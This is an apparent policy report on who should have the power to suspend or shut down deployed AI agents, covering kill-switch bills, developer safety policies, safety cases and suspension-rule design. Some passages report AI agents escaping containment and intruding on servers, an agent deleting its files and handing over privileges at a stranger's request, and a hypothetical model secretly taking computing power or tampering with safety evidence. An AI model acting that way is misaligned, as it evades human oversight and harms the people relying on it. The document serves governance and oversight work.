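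It is unclear whether agencies obey this rule when they depend on a system. The most prominent federal stop of 2026, the February order to drop Anthropic's technology, was not based on any agency's finding that a system had failed the minimum practices. A better test of the rule would be a case in which an agency had to discontinue a tool that it liked and had no replacement for.

The guidance from NIST is milder and voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring it, but its trigger is unusually broad. Manage 2.4 advises organisations to have working mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use, and to assign people responsibility for them. It doesn't require a danger to life, a serious incident or even a broken rule, so the head of claims could cite it to stop an agent that was merely pricing repairs wrongly.

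### The AI Kill Switch Act

Of the proposed bills, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would change federal law most. It would require developers above a certain size to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend an identified pattern of use, and shut the system down. After an incident that meets the bill's definition, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action, from slowing the technology to shutting it down.

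The bill's best feature is its range of controls. In June, Anthropic cut off everyone. A developer that could suspend one pattern of use might not have to do that, though the bill would not necessarily have helped Anthropic sort users by nationality.

Under the bill, a developer could also ask for reconsideration of the order within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could then take the case to a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would also have to preserve the model and its records, which investigators would need to find the fault.

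Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on the order and doesn't say what would allow the system to restart. The Secretary would also have to wait for an incident, as authorities do under Vietnam's Article 12. By early October the bill had one cosponsor and was in a House subcommittee. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

An earlier bill, California's SB 1047, gave more weight to the harm a shutdown could cause. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down the model, its training and any versions they controlled, after considering whether the shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Very few other proposals address what depends on the model, although that may determine whether anyone is willing to shut it down.

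### What the developers promise

Frontier developers publish policies that state when they will hold back a model. Perez compared the versions in force in early October 2026.

| Policy | When the company would hold back | A model already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | It will delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of three scenarios about its competitors | No provision |
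| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | It will withhold deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable | No provision |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | It will halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards | No provision |

All three treat a model's release as the main decision, though a fault may appear only after release, when many people may already depend on the model. The companies can still suspend a running model, as OpenAI did with its long-running model in 2026. But a company without a suspension policy has to decide during the crisis how much evidence justifies a suspension and what conditions must be met to restart the model, when it stands to lose the most money from strict standards.

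Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that a new version of the company's policy had dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change addresses the worry about losing customers to less careful rivals, but it makes Anthropic's caution depend on how well those rivals are doing, which has no bearing on whether its own model is safe. The policy still allows a voluntary delay like the one Anthropic announced in November, but outsiders can't count on one.

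OpenAI's commitment proved weaker than it sounds. In August, the company kept developing Astra, under restrictions, although the model might have reached the Critical level. The policy's condition for restarting development is also fairly easy to meet, because OpenAI only has to specify adequate safeguards, not show that they work. Those safeguards rely heavily on containing the model, and OpenAI's agents escaped containment in July and September.

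Anthropic's policy acknowledges that once AI systems do much of a company's research, they may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and they may be good at hiding things. It therefore requires very high standards of evidence. Perez objects that a high standard doesn't help much against a system that can tamper with the evidence.

Two less prominent documents come closer to covering a running system. In its 2022 Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft asks its developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off its features, and how long each would take to reach every user. Most organisations in the ISACA poll lacked this information. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, commits developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they themselves judge its risks to be unacceptable.

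### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead in particular conditions. Industries such as nuclear power and railways use them. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea to its own work. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue training.

A safety case also makes it easier to decide when to suspend a system, because it lists what has to be true for the system to be safe. Suppose the insurer's team argues that the agent is safe because it can pay no more than $5,000 per claim, handlers recheck 2% of its refusals every week, and a person can take over within an hour. If any of these stops being true, the argument no longer holds, and the head of claims can suspend the agent without first proving that it has harmed anyone.

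OpenAI's pause in September shows how this can work. The company had considered a training run safe because it believed the model couldn't reach the live internet, and it stopped because that belief turned out to be false.

The same episode shows the weakness of safety cases, because OpenAI believed its assumption until an agent disproved it. A team that wants to keep a system running may write a persuasive argument that overlooks the condition that matters. If nobody outside the team examines the case, the owner now bears the burden of proof but still decides whether that burden has been met.

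### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed in November

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed new limits on AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a federal law. He still opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

This was Anthropic's third attempt in six months to describe a power to block models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June the company wanted a government agency to be able to block or pull any model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can refuse to approve a plane. Anthropic (2026) admitted it was more confident about some parts of that framework than others.

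By October the company had drafted a much narrower bill. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) puts the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) reports that the danger would also have to be imminent, and that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the release. Neely credits the company with proposing a test that a court can enforce. But he warns that a regulated party tends to propose standards it can already meet, and that much depends on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". The company had not published the full draft.

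The November proposals are broader again. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists them in detail:

- Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, after following a defined administrative process.
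- Evaluators with access like an employee's would work inside every frontier company, as bank supervisors do.
- A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and matching safety requirements. It could block a model that passed a threshold without meeting them, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

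The waiting period applies to everyone, whether or not there is evidence of a fault. This avoids arguments over the burden of proof and gives evaluators time to find problems before the model helps build its successor. It also delays harmless models, and Amodei would probably allow exceptions for safety work. The thresholds put the burden of proof on the developer, since a model that crosses one stays blocked until its safeguards are adequate.

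Most of these powers would stop a model before anyone depends on it, when stopping it is least disruptive. But the June framework's power to withdraw a model is closer to what a government would need if it found a serious fault in a product that thousands of companies already used.

OpenAI's post the same day also put the burden of proof on developers. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The limits would apply across the industry and could change as safeguards improve. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

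OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes this as OpenAI's closest approximation of a model's IQ. A shared number would make it harder for a company to deny that it had reached a threshold. But perplexity doesn't measure how dangerous a model is or how well anyone can monitor it. Those harder parts of the test still need a measure and somebody independent to apply it.

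In its November post, OpenAI argued that its September pause had been costly and that common standards would let developers be cautious without falling behind. The post appealed mainly to other developers, though OpenAI had already asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment may gain an advantage over those that keep it, which is the problem common standards are supposed to solve.

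### Who checks the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's plan the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control the off switch. Le Pogam also expects large companies to use the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

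The order of June 2026 makes Le Pogam's worry about officials reasonable, but the government issued it without a law like the one Amodei proposes. A statute can require written reasons, set a deadline and let a court overturn the decision, all of which were missing in June. The October draft required a judge to agree first. Amodei's "defined administrative process" could provide similar protection or very little, depending on what Congress wrote into it. Le Pogam's objection is therefore a better reason to write those checks into the law than to leave the government using export controls.

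His point about smaller companies depends on which companies the rules cover. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that sample legislation Anthropic circulated would define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, about a hundredth of what today's largest models use. That would cover many models far from the frontier. The June framework had the same computing threshold, but The Decoder notes that it applied only to developers that also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That second condition would exempt most start-ups.

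Other critics worry that the regulator would be too close to Anthropic. A Hot Air article argues that the organisations able to evaluate frontier models share funders and personal ties with the company. It relies partly on gossip about people's private lives, but evaluators do need financial independence from the companies they inspect. After Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) had already asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

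In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz fears that the rules would be too weak. He supports mandatory risk assessments but thinks a company could satisfy them only on paper. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one of its own. He also says that developers, to protect trade secrets, have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. An agency with the power to block a model would then have to rely on evidence selected by the developer.

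Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go much further, banning AI too powerful for humans to control. In this report's terms, the ban would be closer to a withdrawal than a suspension, and it would apply before anyone had built the system.

An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei would respond by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to foreign data centres, to give American companies time to be careful. Hot Air replies that one Chinese model already ranks less than a point behind OpenAI's best on one index. If that ranking is a fair measure, American companies may have little time.

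*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. The new Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that kill switches might attract large majorities from both parties. However, President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

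## Who should hold the power to suspend?

Amodei's November proposals would give a federal agency the power to block a model. No agency could have stopped the insurer's claims agent on the afternoon the head of claims first became suspicious, because nobody outside the company would have known there was a problem. But most of the people who could have acted that afternoon worked for the company that profited from the agent. The table compares nine candidates, based on rough judgements.

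| Who | Speed | Knowledge | Independence | Main risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line staff | Minutes | See single errors, rarely the pattern | Low if their manager owns the system | Frequent false alarms |
| On-call engineer | Minutes | Knows the software, less about harm to customers | Low | Restarting too soon, because the job is to restore service |
| Safety officer | Hours | Broad but mostly second-hand | Fairly high with a separate reporting line | Too much caution |
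| Board committee | Days | Whatever managers report | Mixed, since it answers for profits too | Protecting the company's reputation |
| Developer | Minutes once it decides | Best on the model, weak on each operator's work | Low | Cutting off every customer over one problem |
| Infrastructure provider | Minutes | Little | Fairly high, unless the customer is a large one | Cutting off unrelated work |
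| Outside evaluator | Weeks | Good with full access | High if the developer doesn't choose or pay it | Exaggerating a finding for publicity |
| Regulator | Hours to months | Depends on reports and inspections | High from the company, lower from politicians | Political pressure |
| Court | Weeks to years | Whatever the parties present | Very high | Delay by a party with more money |

The candidates who could suspend a system fastest tend to be the least independent, though the owner of the computers under attack can be an exception. In July 2026 Hugging Face's security team stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing whose agents they were, and Perez reports that OpenAI took another four days to discover that they were its own. The team needed no authority over the agents because it controlled its own servers, but it couldn't stop them from attacking anyone else.

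Boards have plenty of formal authority but may still be unable to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. According to CEIBS's *Trusting machines*, hundreds of employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and the directors who had dismissed him stepped down. Firing an executive is different from suspending a model, but a board that halted the company's main product might face a similar revolt.

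How quickly a regulator can act depends on the statute. Perez notes that an American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court. The environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order, lasting up to 60 days, when a lawsuit isn't practicable.

### Toyota's andon cord

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord. A light on a board, called an andon, shows where the problem is, and a team leader comes to help. The line keeps moving in the meantime, and that section of it stops only if the leader hasn't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the workstation.

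Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard Business School case study *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992) describes a plant in Kentucky where the average worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and typically only one of those pulls stopped the line. A worker can therefore raise a weak suspicion with little disruption. The worker also doesn't have to persuade anyone to stop the line, because it stops automatically if the team leader ignores the signal.

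Railways once used a similar default. Perez found it in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which required a driver whose train set off a detonator, a small explosive charge on the rail, to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. On modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations often alerts the driver, who decides where to stop, instead of stopping the train immediately. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response. About 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that anyone had received it.

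The cord does not work without managers who welcome its use. *NUMMI*, a 2010 radio documentary by This American Life, describes a California factory that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors. A worker from the years when GM ran it alone remembered the line continuing to move after a man fell into the pit. Under Toyota's methods, many of the same workers began producing much better cars, but GM struggled to spread the methods to its other plants, where managers were used to keeping the line moving no matter what happened. Toyota had also changed the training, the teams and the relationship with the union, so the improvement was not due to the cord alone.

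The insurer could give its handlers a button that holds a doubtful claim and calls an experienced colleague. If nobody responds within an hour, the agent would stop deciding claims of that type. This would work well for visible mistakes but less well for a slight bias spread over thousands of claims, because no single handler would see enough claims to notice it.

### Stop-work authority

Many hazardous industries let any worker halt a dangerous job. An American rule for offshore oil and gas, adopted in 2013, requires companies to give everyone on a facility the responsibility and authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Work may resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger is over, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

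The 2012 Chevron refinery fire shows how little a formal right to stop work may achieve. Chevron already had a stop-work policy. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's final report, some of the people dealing with the leaking pipe were uneasy and recommended shutting down the unit, but they left the decision to the managers present. The pipe then ruptured and engulfed 19 workers in a vapour cloud, though all escaped.

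Stopping a colleague from climbing without a harness is easier than shutting down part of a refinery in front of senior managers. A company that counts how often workers use their authority to stop work may therefore learn mostly about the easier cases. Suspending the claims agent is more like shutting down the refinery unit, so handlers need to know that they are allowed to suspend the whole agent, and they should have practised doing it.

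### Monitoring committees in clinical trials

A clinical trial's data monitoring committee has less power than a worker with a cord but much more independence. While a large trial is under way, the company paying for it usually doesn't see which treatment group is doing better. A separate statistician prepares the comparison for the committee, whose members are doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the result. They recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the company or other sponsor normally makes the final decision.

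The committee for Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug, had great influence although it could only advise. On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive praised the drug to investors. Two days later, the committee reported that of the roughly 15,000 people in the trial, 82 taking the drug had died, compared with 51 of the others, and recommended stopping. Pfizer ended the trial the same day. A company that ignored such advice would later have to explain why it kept giving people the drug.

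A committee is also more effective if it can speak to someone besides the company. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced 79% efficacy in its American vaccine trial. The trial's committee told the company and government scientists that it was concerned about outdated data in the announcement, and a government institute made the concern public within about a day. AstraZeneca soon published an updated figure of 76%. This was a small correction, but the company could not keep the disagreement private.

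The insurer could have a similar committee review the hidden sample of claims that handlers decide independently. The statistician would send the results to the committee before the claims team saw them, so that the team couldn't explain them away first. But many monitoring committees meet only every few months, which is often enough to catch a slow drift in the agent's decisions but not to stop wrong payments on the day they go out.

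### Should the team that profits decide?

In *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), Wallace, who runs AI and data governance at Adobe, argues that the power to stop a system should sit outside the team that gains from it. Ethics officers and governance councils can usually raise a concern or make a recommendation, but the decision generally belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets. At Adobe, every AI system has a named owner, and a central steering committee with escalation authority reports to the trust and security organisation instead of the product team.

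The argument fits the cases in which institutions ignored known faults. Robodebt's managers had budgeted for its savings, and the Post Office had its prosecutions to protect. But the article gives no data on how many companies have the problem and describes no case in which Adobe's committee stopped anything. A separate reporting line also still ends at the same chief executive, who may care about revenue just as much.

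A common reply is that outsiders know too little about the agent to act in time. The head of claims understands it better than a security executive does, and may notice a fault weeks earlier. If only the security executive could suspend the agent, the head of claims would have to explain the problem to her while the payments continued.

Knowing a system well can also mislead people. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, during a release of toxic gas that killed four workers. Perez quotes the investigators' finding that staff blamed a long-standing problem with water in the pipes. That explanation was wrong, but it came readily to staff who knew the plant well. An outsider might have asked them to check it.

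The insurer can give both the head of claims and the safety officer the power to suspend the agent, so that neither needs the other's agreement. The person who profits from the agent should not be able to overrule a suspension someone else ordered.

Duffus and May (2026) argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that a named person should hold the power, because a committee that shares responsibility tends to stall when speed matters. In a survey of 230 American banking professionals, about 72% named either kill-switch procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. Duffus and May work for Wolters Kluwer, which ran the survey and sells compliance products to banks, so it had an interest in finding a problem. Still, they usefully warn that the person a bank names to stop a system may have no real power if a supplier runs the system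 and the contract gives the bank no right to intervene.

The insurer is in a better position because it controls its own payment credentials. It would lose that advantage if it hired a firm whose AI phoned customers directly. Sidney, in Nextgov, wants government contracts to guarantee access to logs and test information, notice of changes, and rights to intervene. The insurer should ask for the same, because a right to stop the system is of little use if the insurer can't see what the system is doing.

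### Perez's proposals

Perez would spread the power to stop an AI agent among everyone who controls part of it, from the developer to the company that supplies the computing. Each would have a legal duty to maintain a way of stopping its part and to use it when ordered. Someone else could hold the legal authority to give that order. For example, a regulator might order a cloud company to use a control that the regulator could never operate itself. Before deployment, all these companies would have to agree on a binding plan for working together.

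He supports this with the case of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers had to work together to contain it. One participant later said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because its members would have quit. Those companies all wanted to stop the worm, but they might cooperate much less willingly if ordered to switch off a paying customer.

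His second proposal is to give the agency that oversees an AI system emergency authority over infrastructure. The agency could order three kinds of companies to interrupt a particular activity: computing providers, model hosts, and operators of the gateways that carry agents' requests to their tools. It could do this only when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. The order would have to identify the activity, limit disruption to other users, give reasons, and state what would allow the activity to resume and who could certify that this had happened. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and the affected companies could get a prompt review.

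These limits would have answered several complaints about the June directive. An official could still abuse the power by describing almost any model as an imminent threat, and a company might obey before anyone reviewed the claim. An owner could also withhold evidence until the order expired, so the agency needs enforceable access to it, which is Perez's third proposal.

He would change the EU's rules in three ways. Operators would be able to see the developer's test records for the system they use. They would report serious incidents to the authority and the developer at the same time; the AI Act now requires them to tell the developer first. If an operator provided credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. A head of claims who found a serious fault in a system subject to these rules could start an inquiry covering every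 other company that used it.

Outside evaluators would gain legal rights to inspect models and testing methods, challenge a developer's findings and get an answer from the authority. At present, the EU's panel of scientific experts can warn about a general-purpose model but can't itself compel the developer to give access. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 with up to five approved verification organisations, but developers won't have to take part. Perez leaves open how the public would oversee the evaluators.

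He also discusses a proposal for processors that stop working unless somebody regularly renews their permission to run. As with Toyota's cord, the default is to stop if nobody acts. But whoever issued the permissions would hold enormous power, and a mistake by them could switch off work unrelated to the fault.

Perez expects some stops to fail no matter who orders them, so he would require any physical equipment an agent controls to have a manual stop that anyone present can use. He would also require a delay before certain irreversible actions, such as large transfers of money. This affects the choice of who holds the power to suspend, because a delay of several hours would let a safety officer prevent a payment that otherwise only an engineer could have caught.

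### One person to stop, several to restart

The insurer could let the head of claims, the safety officer and a senior claims handler each suspend the agent alone. Suppose the three judge independently and, to use invented figures, each has a 60% chance of noticing a fault in a week when there is one and a 5% chance of suspecting a fault in a week when there isn't.

| Number who must agree to suspend | Chance of suspension in a faulty week | Chance of suspension in a sound week |
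|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | 14% |
| Two | 65% | 0.7% |
| Three | 22% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false alarms but leaves the agent running in nearly four faulty weeks out of five. Letting one person act catches most faults and causes about seven unnecessary suspensions a year.

Under an asymmetric rule, one person can suspend the agent for a day, but two of three reviewers must agree to keep it off longer. The head of claims owns the agent, so an internal auditor should take her place among the reviewers. If each reviewer has a 90% chance of recognising a real fault after a day's investigation, together they would confirm about 97% of the real faults that reached them. The insurer would then suspend the agent and keep it off in about 91% of faulty weeks, compared with 63% if it also took two people to start a suspension. If each reviewer also has a 1% chance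 of wrongly seeing a fault, hardly any false alarms would last beyond the first day.

At the earlier figure of $140,000 for a one-day suspension, seven false alarms would still cost about $1m a year. If one person acting alone could only narrow the agent's work, at roughly $12,000 a day, the same false alarms would cost under $90,000. The insurer might therefore let anyone on the list narrow the agent's work freely, but let one person suspend it only when narrowing wouldn't contain the suspected harm.

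The calculation overstates how well the rule works if all three people read the same dashboard, because they would miss the same faults. Choosing people with different sources of information helps. The handler talks to customers, the safety officer sees the hidden sample, and the auditor can check bank records.

The three reviewers may deadlock if one is ill and the other two disagree. If the agent then restarts automatically, reviewers who support it can get their way by not turning up, and if it stays off, those who oppose it can do the same. The insurer could return the agent to narrowed use and give a named director one more day to decide. If two reviewers confirm the suspension, it should continue until the owner meets the restart conditions and two people who don't profit from the agent approve the restart.

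An angry employee could sabotage the agent by suspending it every morning. After the reviewers reject one suspension, the insurer could require the same person to have new evidence or a colleague's support before suspending the agent again. Short stops also limit the damage. Perez cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. The agent's owner can also sabotage the rule by choosing friendly reviewers, so the board should appoint the reviewers.

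If suspensions become too common, staff will find ways around them. MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT, describes a company it calls FinCo, where generative AI first spread unchecked, then stalled under central control, after which unsanctioned use returned. FinCo was controlling the adoption of AI, not stopping a system already in use, but the temptation for staff would be similar. The reviewers should publish internally the number of false alarms, without treating each one as misconduct.

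### Genuine orders and absent officials

In 2017 investigators found malware called Triton in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An organisation that creates a powerful way to stop a system also has to protect that mechanism from attack.

Perez argues that the checks on who is giving an order, and the means of carrying it out, must be independent of the agent. The agent should not be able to decide whether an order applies to it. But a long login procedure could delay a real emergency stop, so the insurer can require less verification to suspend the agent than to restart it. For example, one employee might be able to suspend it with her normal work login, while restarting it would take two people with separate credentials. If an order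 comes from outside, such as from someone claiming to be a regulator, the insurer should confirm it by calling back on a known number.

The stop command should also do nothing except stop the system. The agent that obeyed a stranger with a false display name did more harm by deleting its files and handing over its privileges than by shutting itself down. If stopping the system is all the command does, the insurer loses some hours of work when someone forges it.

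Somebody must also be available to receive the order. The June directive reached Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon, and Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The insurer needs a list of deputies with working credentials to cover evenings, holidays and illness. The power should pass to the next person on the list if the previous one doesn't answer within, say, 15 minutes. The safety officer's deputy shouldn't work for the head of claims, or the insurer will lose its independent check whenever the safety officer is away.

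### Protecting people who stop a system

In 1974 two workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to walk on a wire screen high above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands on their files. The Supreme Court did not uphold the federal rule protecting such refusals until 1980. Workers who know about this case may reasonably doubt that the law will protect them in time.

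California and Connecticut now forbid frontier developers from retaliating against safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also keep an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the person who reported, and report quarterly to their officers and directors. These laws protect employees for reporting a danger, not for switching off the product. They also don't cover the insurer's handlers, who work for an operator and would mostly worry about unfair refusals rather than catastrophes.

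The insurer can write its own policy to protect people who suspend the agent. Nobody should lose pay, a bonus or a promotion for ordering a suspension in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false. Because a manager can find another reason for a bad review, someone outside the claims department should approve any disciplinary action against anyone who recently suspended the agent. The policy should not protect pranks or knowingly false reports. London's railway rules make a similar distinction, with fines for people who set off an alarm "without reasonable cause".

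### Accountability for doing nothing

If employees have to justify stopping a system but not leaving it running, their safest choice is to leave it running. Giving everyone the power to stop it can make this worse, because then nobody in particular is responsible for using that power. The insurer can let every handler raise an alarm, but it should give one named person on each shift the duty to answer it.

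That person should record her decision whether or not she suspends the agent. Sidney wants government agencies to be able to reconstruct who chose to continue relying on a system, as well as who approved it. At the insurer, a short note might state what the warning was, why the agent stayed on and when someone would look again. The reviewers could read a sample of these notes alongside the suspensions. They should judge each decision by what the person knew at the time, because punishing everyone whose guess proved wrong would lead the next person to suspend the agent at every alarm.

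## What should a suspension rule contain?

The people who may stop the insurer's claims agent need to know what counts as a reason to act, how far to go, and what happens if nobody answers the phone. A written rule can settle these questions before anyone is under pressure. Much of the thinking about such rules for AI comes from *Deployment Corrections*, the 2023 paper that described the withdrawals of Tay and Galactica.

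### Five corrections and four stages

O'Brien and colleagues wrote for developers that supply frontier models over the internet and can therefore restrict a model after release. Their paper excludes open-source models because a developer has little power over copies that other people run. It sorts possible corrections into five kinds, which the table applies to the insurer.

| Correction | What a developer might do | What the insurer might do |
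|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account, or serve only approved customers | Send landlords' claims to handlers |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Cap the number of payments per hour |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter dangerous outputs | Remove the agent's power to refuse claims |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications | Send storm damage to handlers |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, or destroy it | Switch the agent off |

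Every correction above the last row is a form of narrowing. A developer can combine corrections. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer might keep serving a few safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous model until it had fixed the problem.

The paper divides incident response into four stages, adapted from US government guidance on computer security. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds, names the people who may act, and agrees with important customers on what they will use if the model is switched off. In monitoring, the developer collects evidence about the running model and separates real incidents from false alarms. In execution, the developer first limits the damage and then addresses the cause. In recovery, the developer tests the repaired model, decides whether to bring it back, and investigates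 why earlier checks missed the fault.

This is a good checklist, but the paper illustrates it with invented incidents and offers no evidence of how well the checklist works on AI. It also leaves open some of the hardest choices, including who should have the authority to act, when a correction should happen automatically, and what evidence is needed before a model goes back into use.

Later work fills some of these gaps. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guide for security teams, adds deadlines and a better way to check repairs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), still a bill, uses the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework" and would turn parts of the idea into legal duties. Perez adds expiry dates and asks who should certify that a system may return to service.

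### What the rule covers

A suspension rule should name the developer's model, the program that runs it, the agent's credentials, and the system that monitors it, because "the claims agent" alone is too vague. It should also cover every version of the model. Otherwise the rule could stop applying to the agent after the developer's next update, or a manager could avoid a suspension by moving the work to another product that runs on the same model.

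A hypothetical incident from O'Brien and colleagues shows why versions matter. A developer discovers that its model has been secretly taking extra computing power. The developer shuts the model down and won't replace it with an earlier version until it knows whether that version could do the same.

### Fixed triggers and judgement

Without a written trigger for suspension, people first argue about whether an incident is happening. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* similarly criticizes the White House for intervening over Anthropic's Mythos model without concrete thresholds.

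A trigger can be a measurement, such as a set number of wrong refusals, or a judgement, such as an experienced handler's report that something seems wrong. A measured trigger is less vulnerable to pressure because people choose the number before anyone has a reason to dislike the result. NASA's crosswind limit worked this way. Software can also act on a number faster than a person can, which matters when a fault does damage quickly. In 2012 a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American firm, cost it $440 million in less than an hour.

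But a fixed trigger detects only what its designers thought to measure. The invented model that takes computing power hijacks other customers' requests to get it, so those customers receive answers unrelated to their questions. An automatic limit restricts access when customers mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. In the first hour about 15% of responses are wrong, but people see only about a tenth of those because the rest go to software. If the 3% is a share of all responses, complaints could reach only 1.5%, and the limit wouldn't trip until the error rate had doubled. The insurer would have the same problem if it counted complaints, because most wrongly refused customers never complain.

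People can also game a numerical limit. A manager whose agent will be suspended at ten errors a month has a reason to reclassify the tenth as a "customer misunderstanding". An attacker can space out attempts so that no day looks unusual. A limit can fail even without cheating. Suppose the agent refuses 300 of its 1,500 claims a week, and the rule requires suspension when 5% of refusals are wrong. If the error rate stayed at 4.5% for six months, it would never reach the limit, but about 350 households would wrongly go without their money.

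Judgement can catch these cases, but people relying on judgement alone tend not to act, because a suspension brings immediate blame and nobody sees the harm it prevents. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to set the threshold for corrections too high, because a correction loses them customers and damages their reputation. They offer no measurements to support this, only arguments, but the Post Office and Robodebt cases are both consistent with it.

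The insurer should therefore let people use their judgement to add to the fixed triggers but not to override them. A handler who is uneasy can start an investigation even when every number is within its limit. If a number passes its limit, the insurer takes the specified action first, and anyone who thinks the alarm is false can argue that to the reviewers afterwards.

### How much evidence for each action

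A rule with one threshold for every action will work badly. If the threshold is low, the agent will be off for much of the year, and if it is high, nobody will do anything until the damage is serious. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for drastic ones. The insurer's figures for overpaid claims give the same pattern. Narrowing is worthwhile above a 0.75% chance of a fault, and suspension is worthwhile above 12%.

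A manager on a night shift can't look up the probability of a fault, so the rule should express each limit as something she can see or count. The limits should also depend on who gets hurt. Microsoft contrasts a model that is wrong about medicine with one that is wrong about trivia. The insurer might act on fewer errors when a refusal leaves a family without a usable roof. The insurer should recalculate the limits every year and tell the board if the suspension limit has risen.

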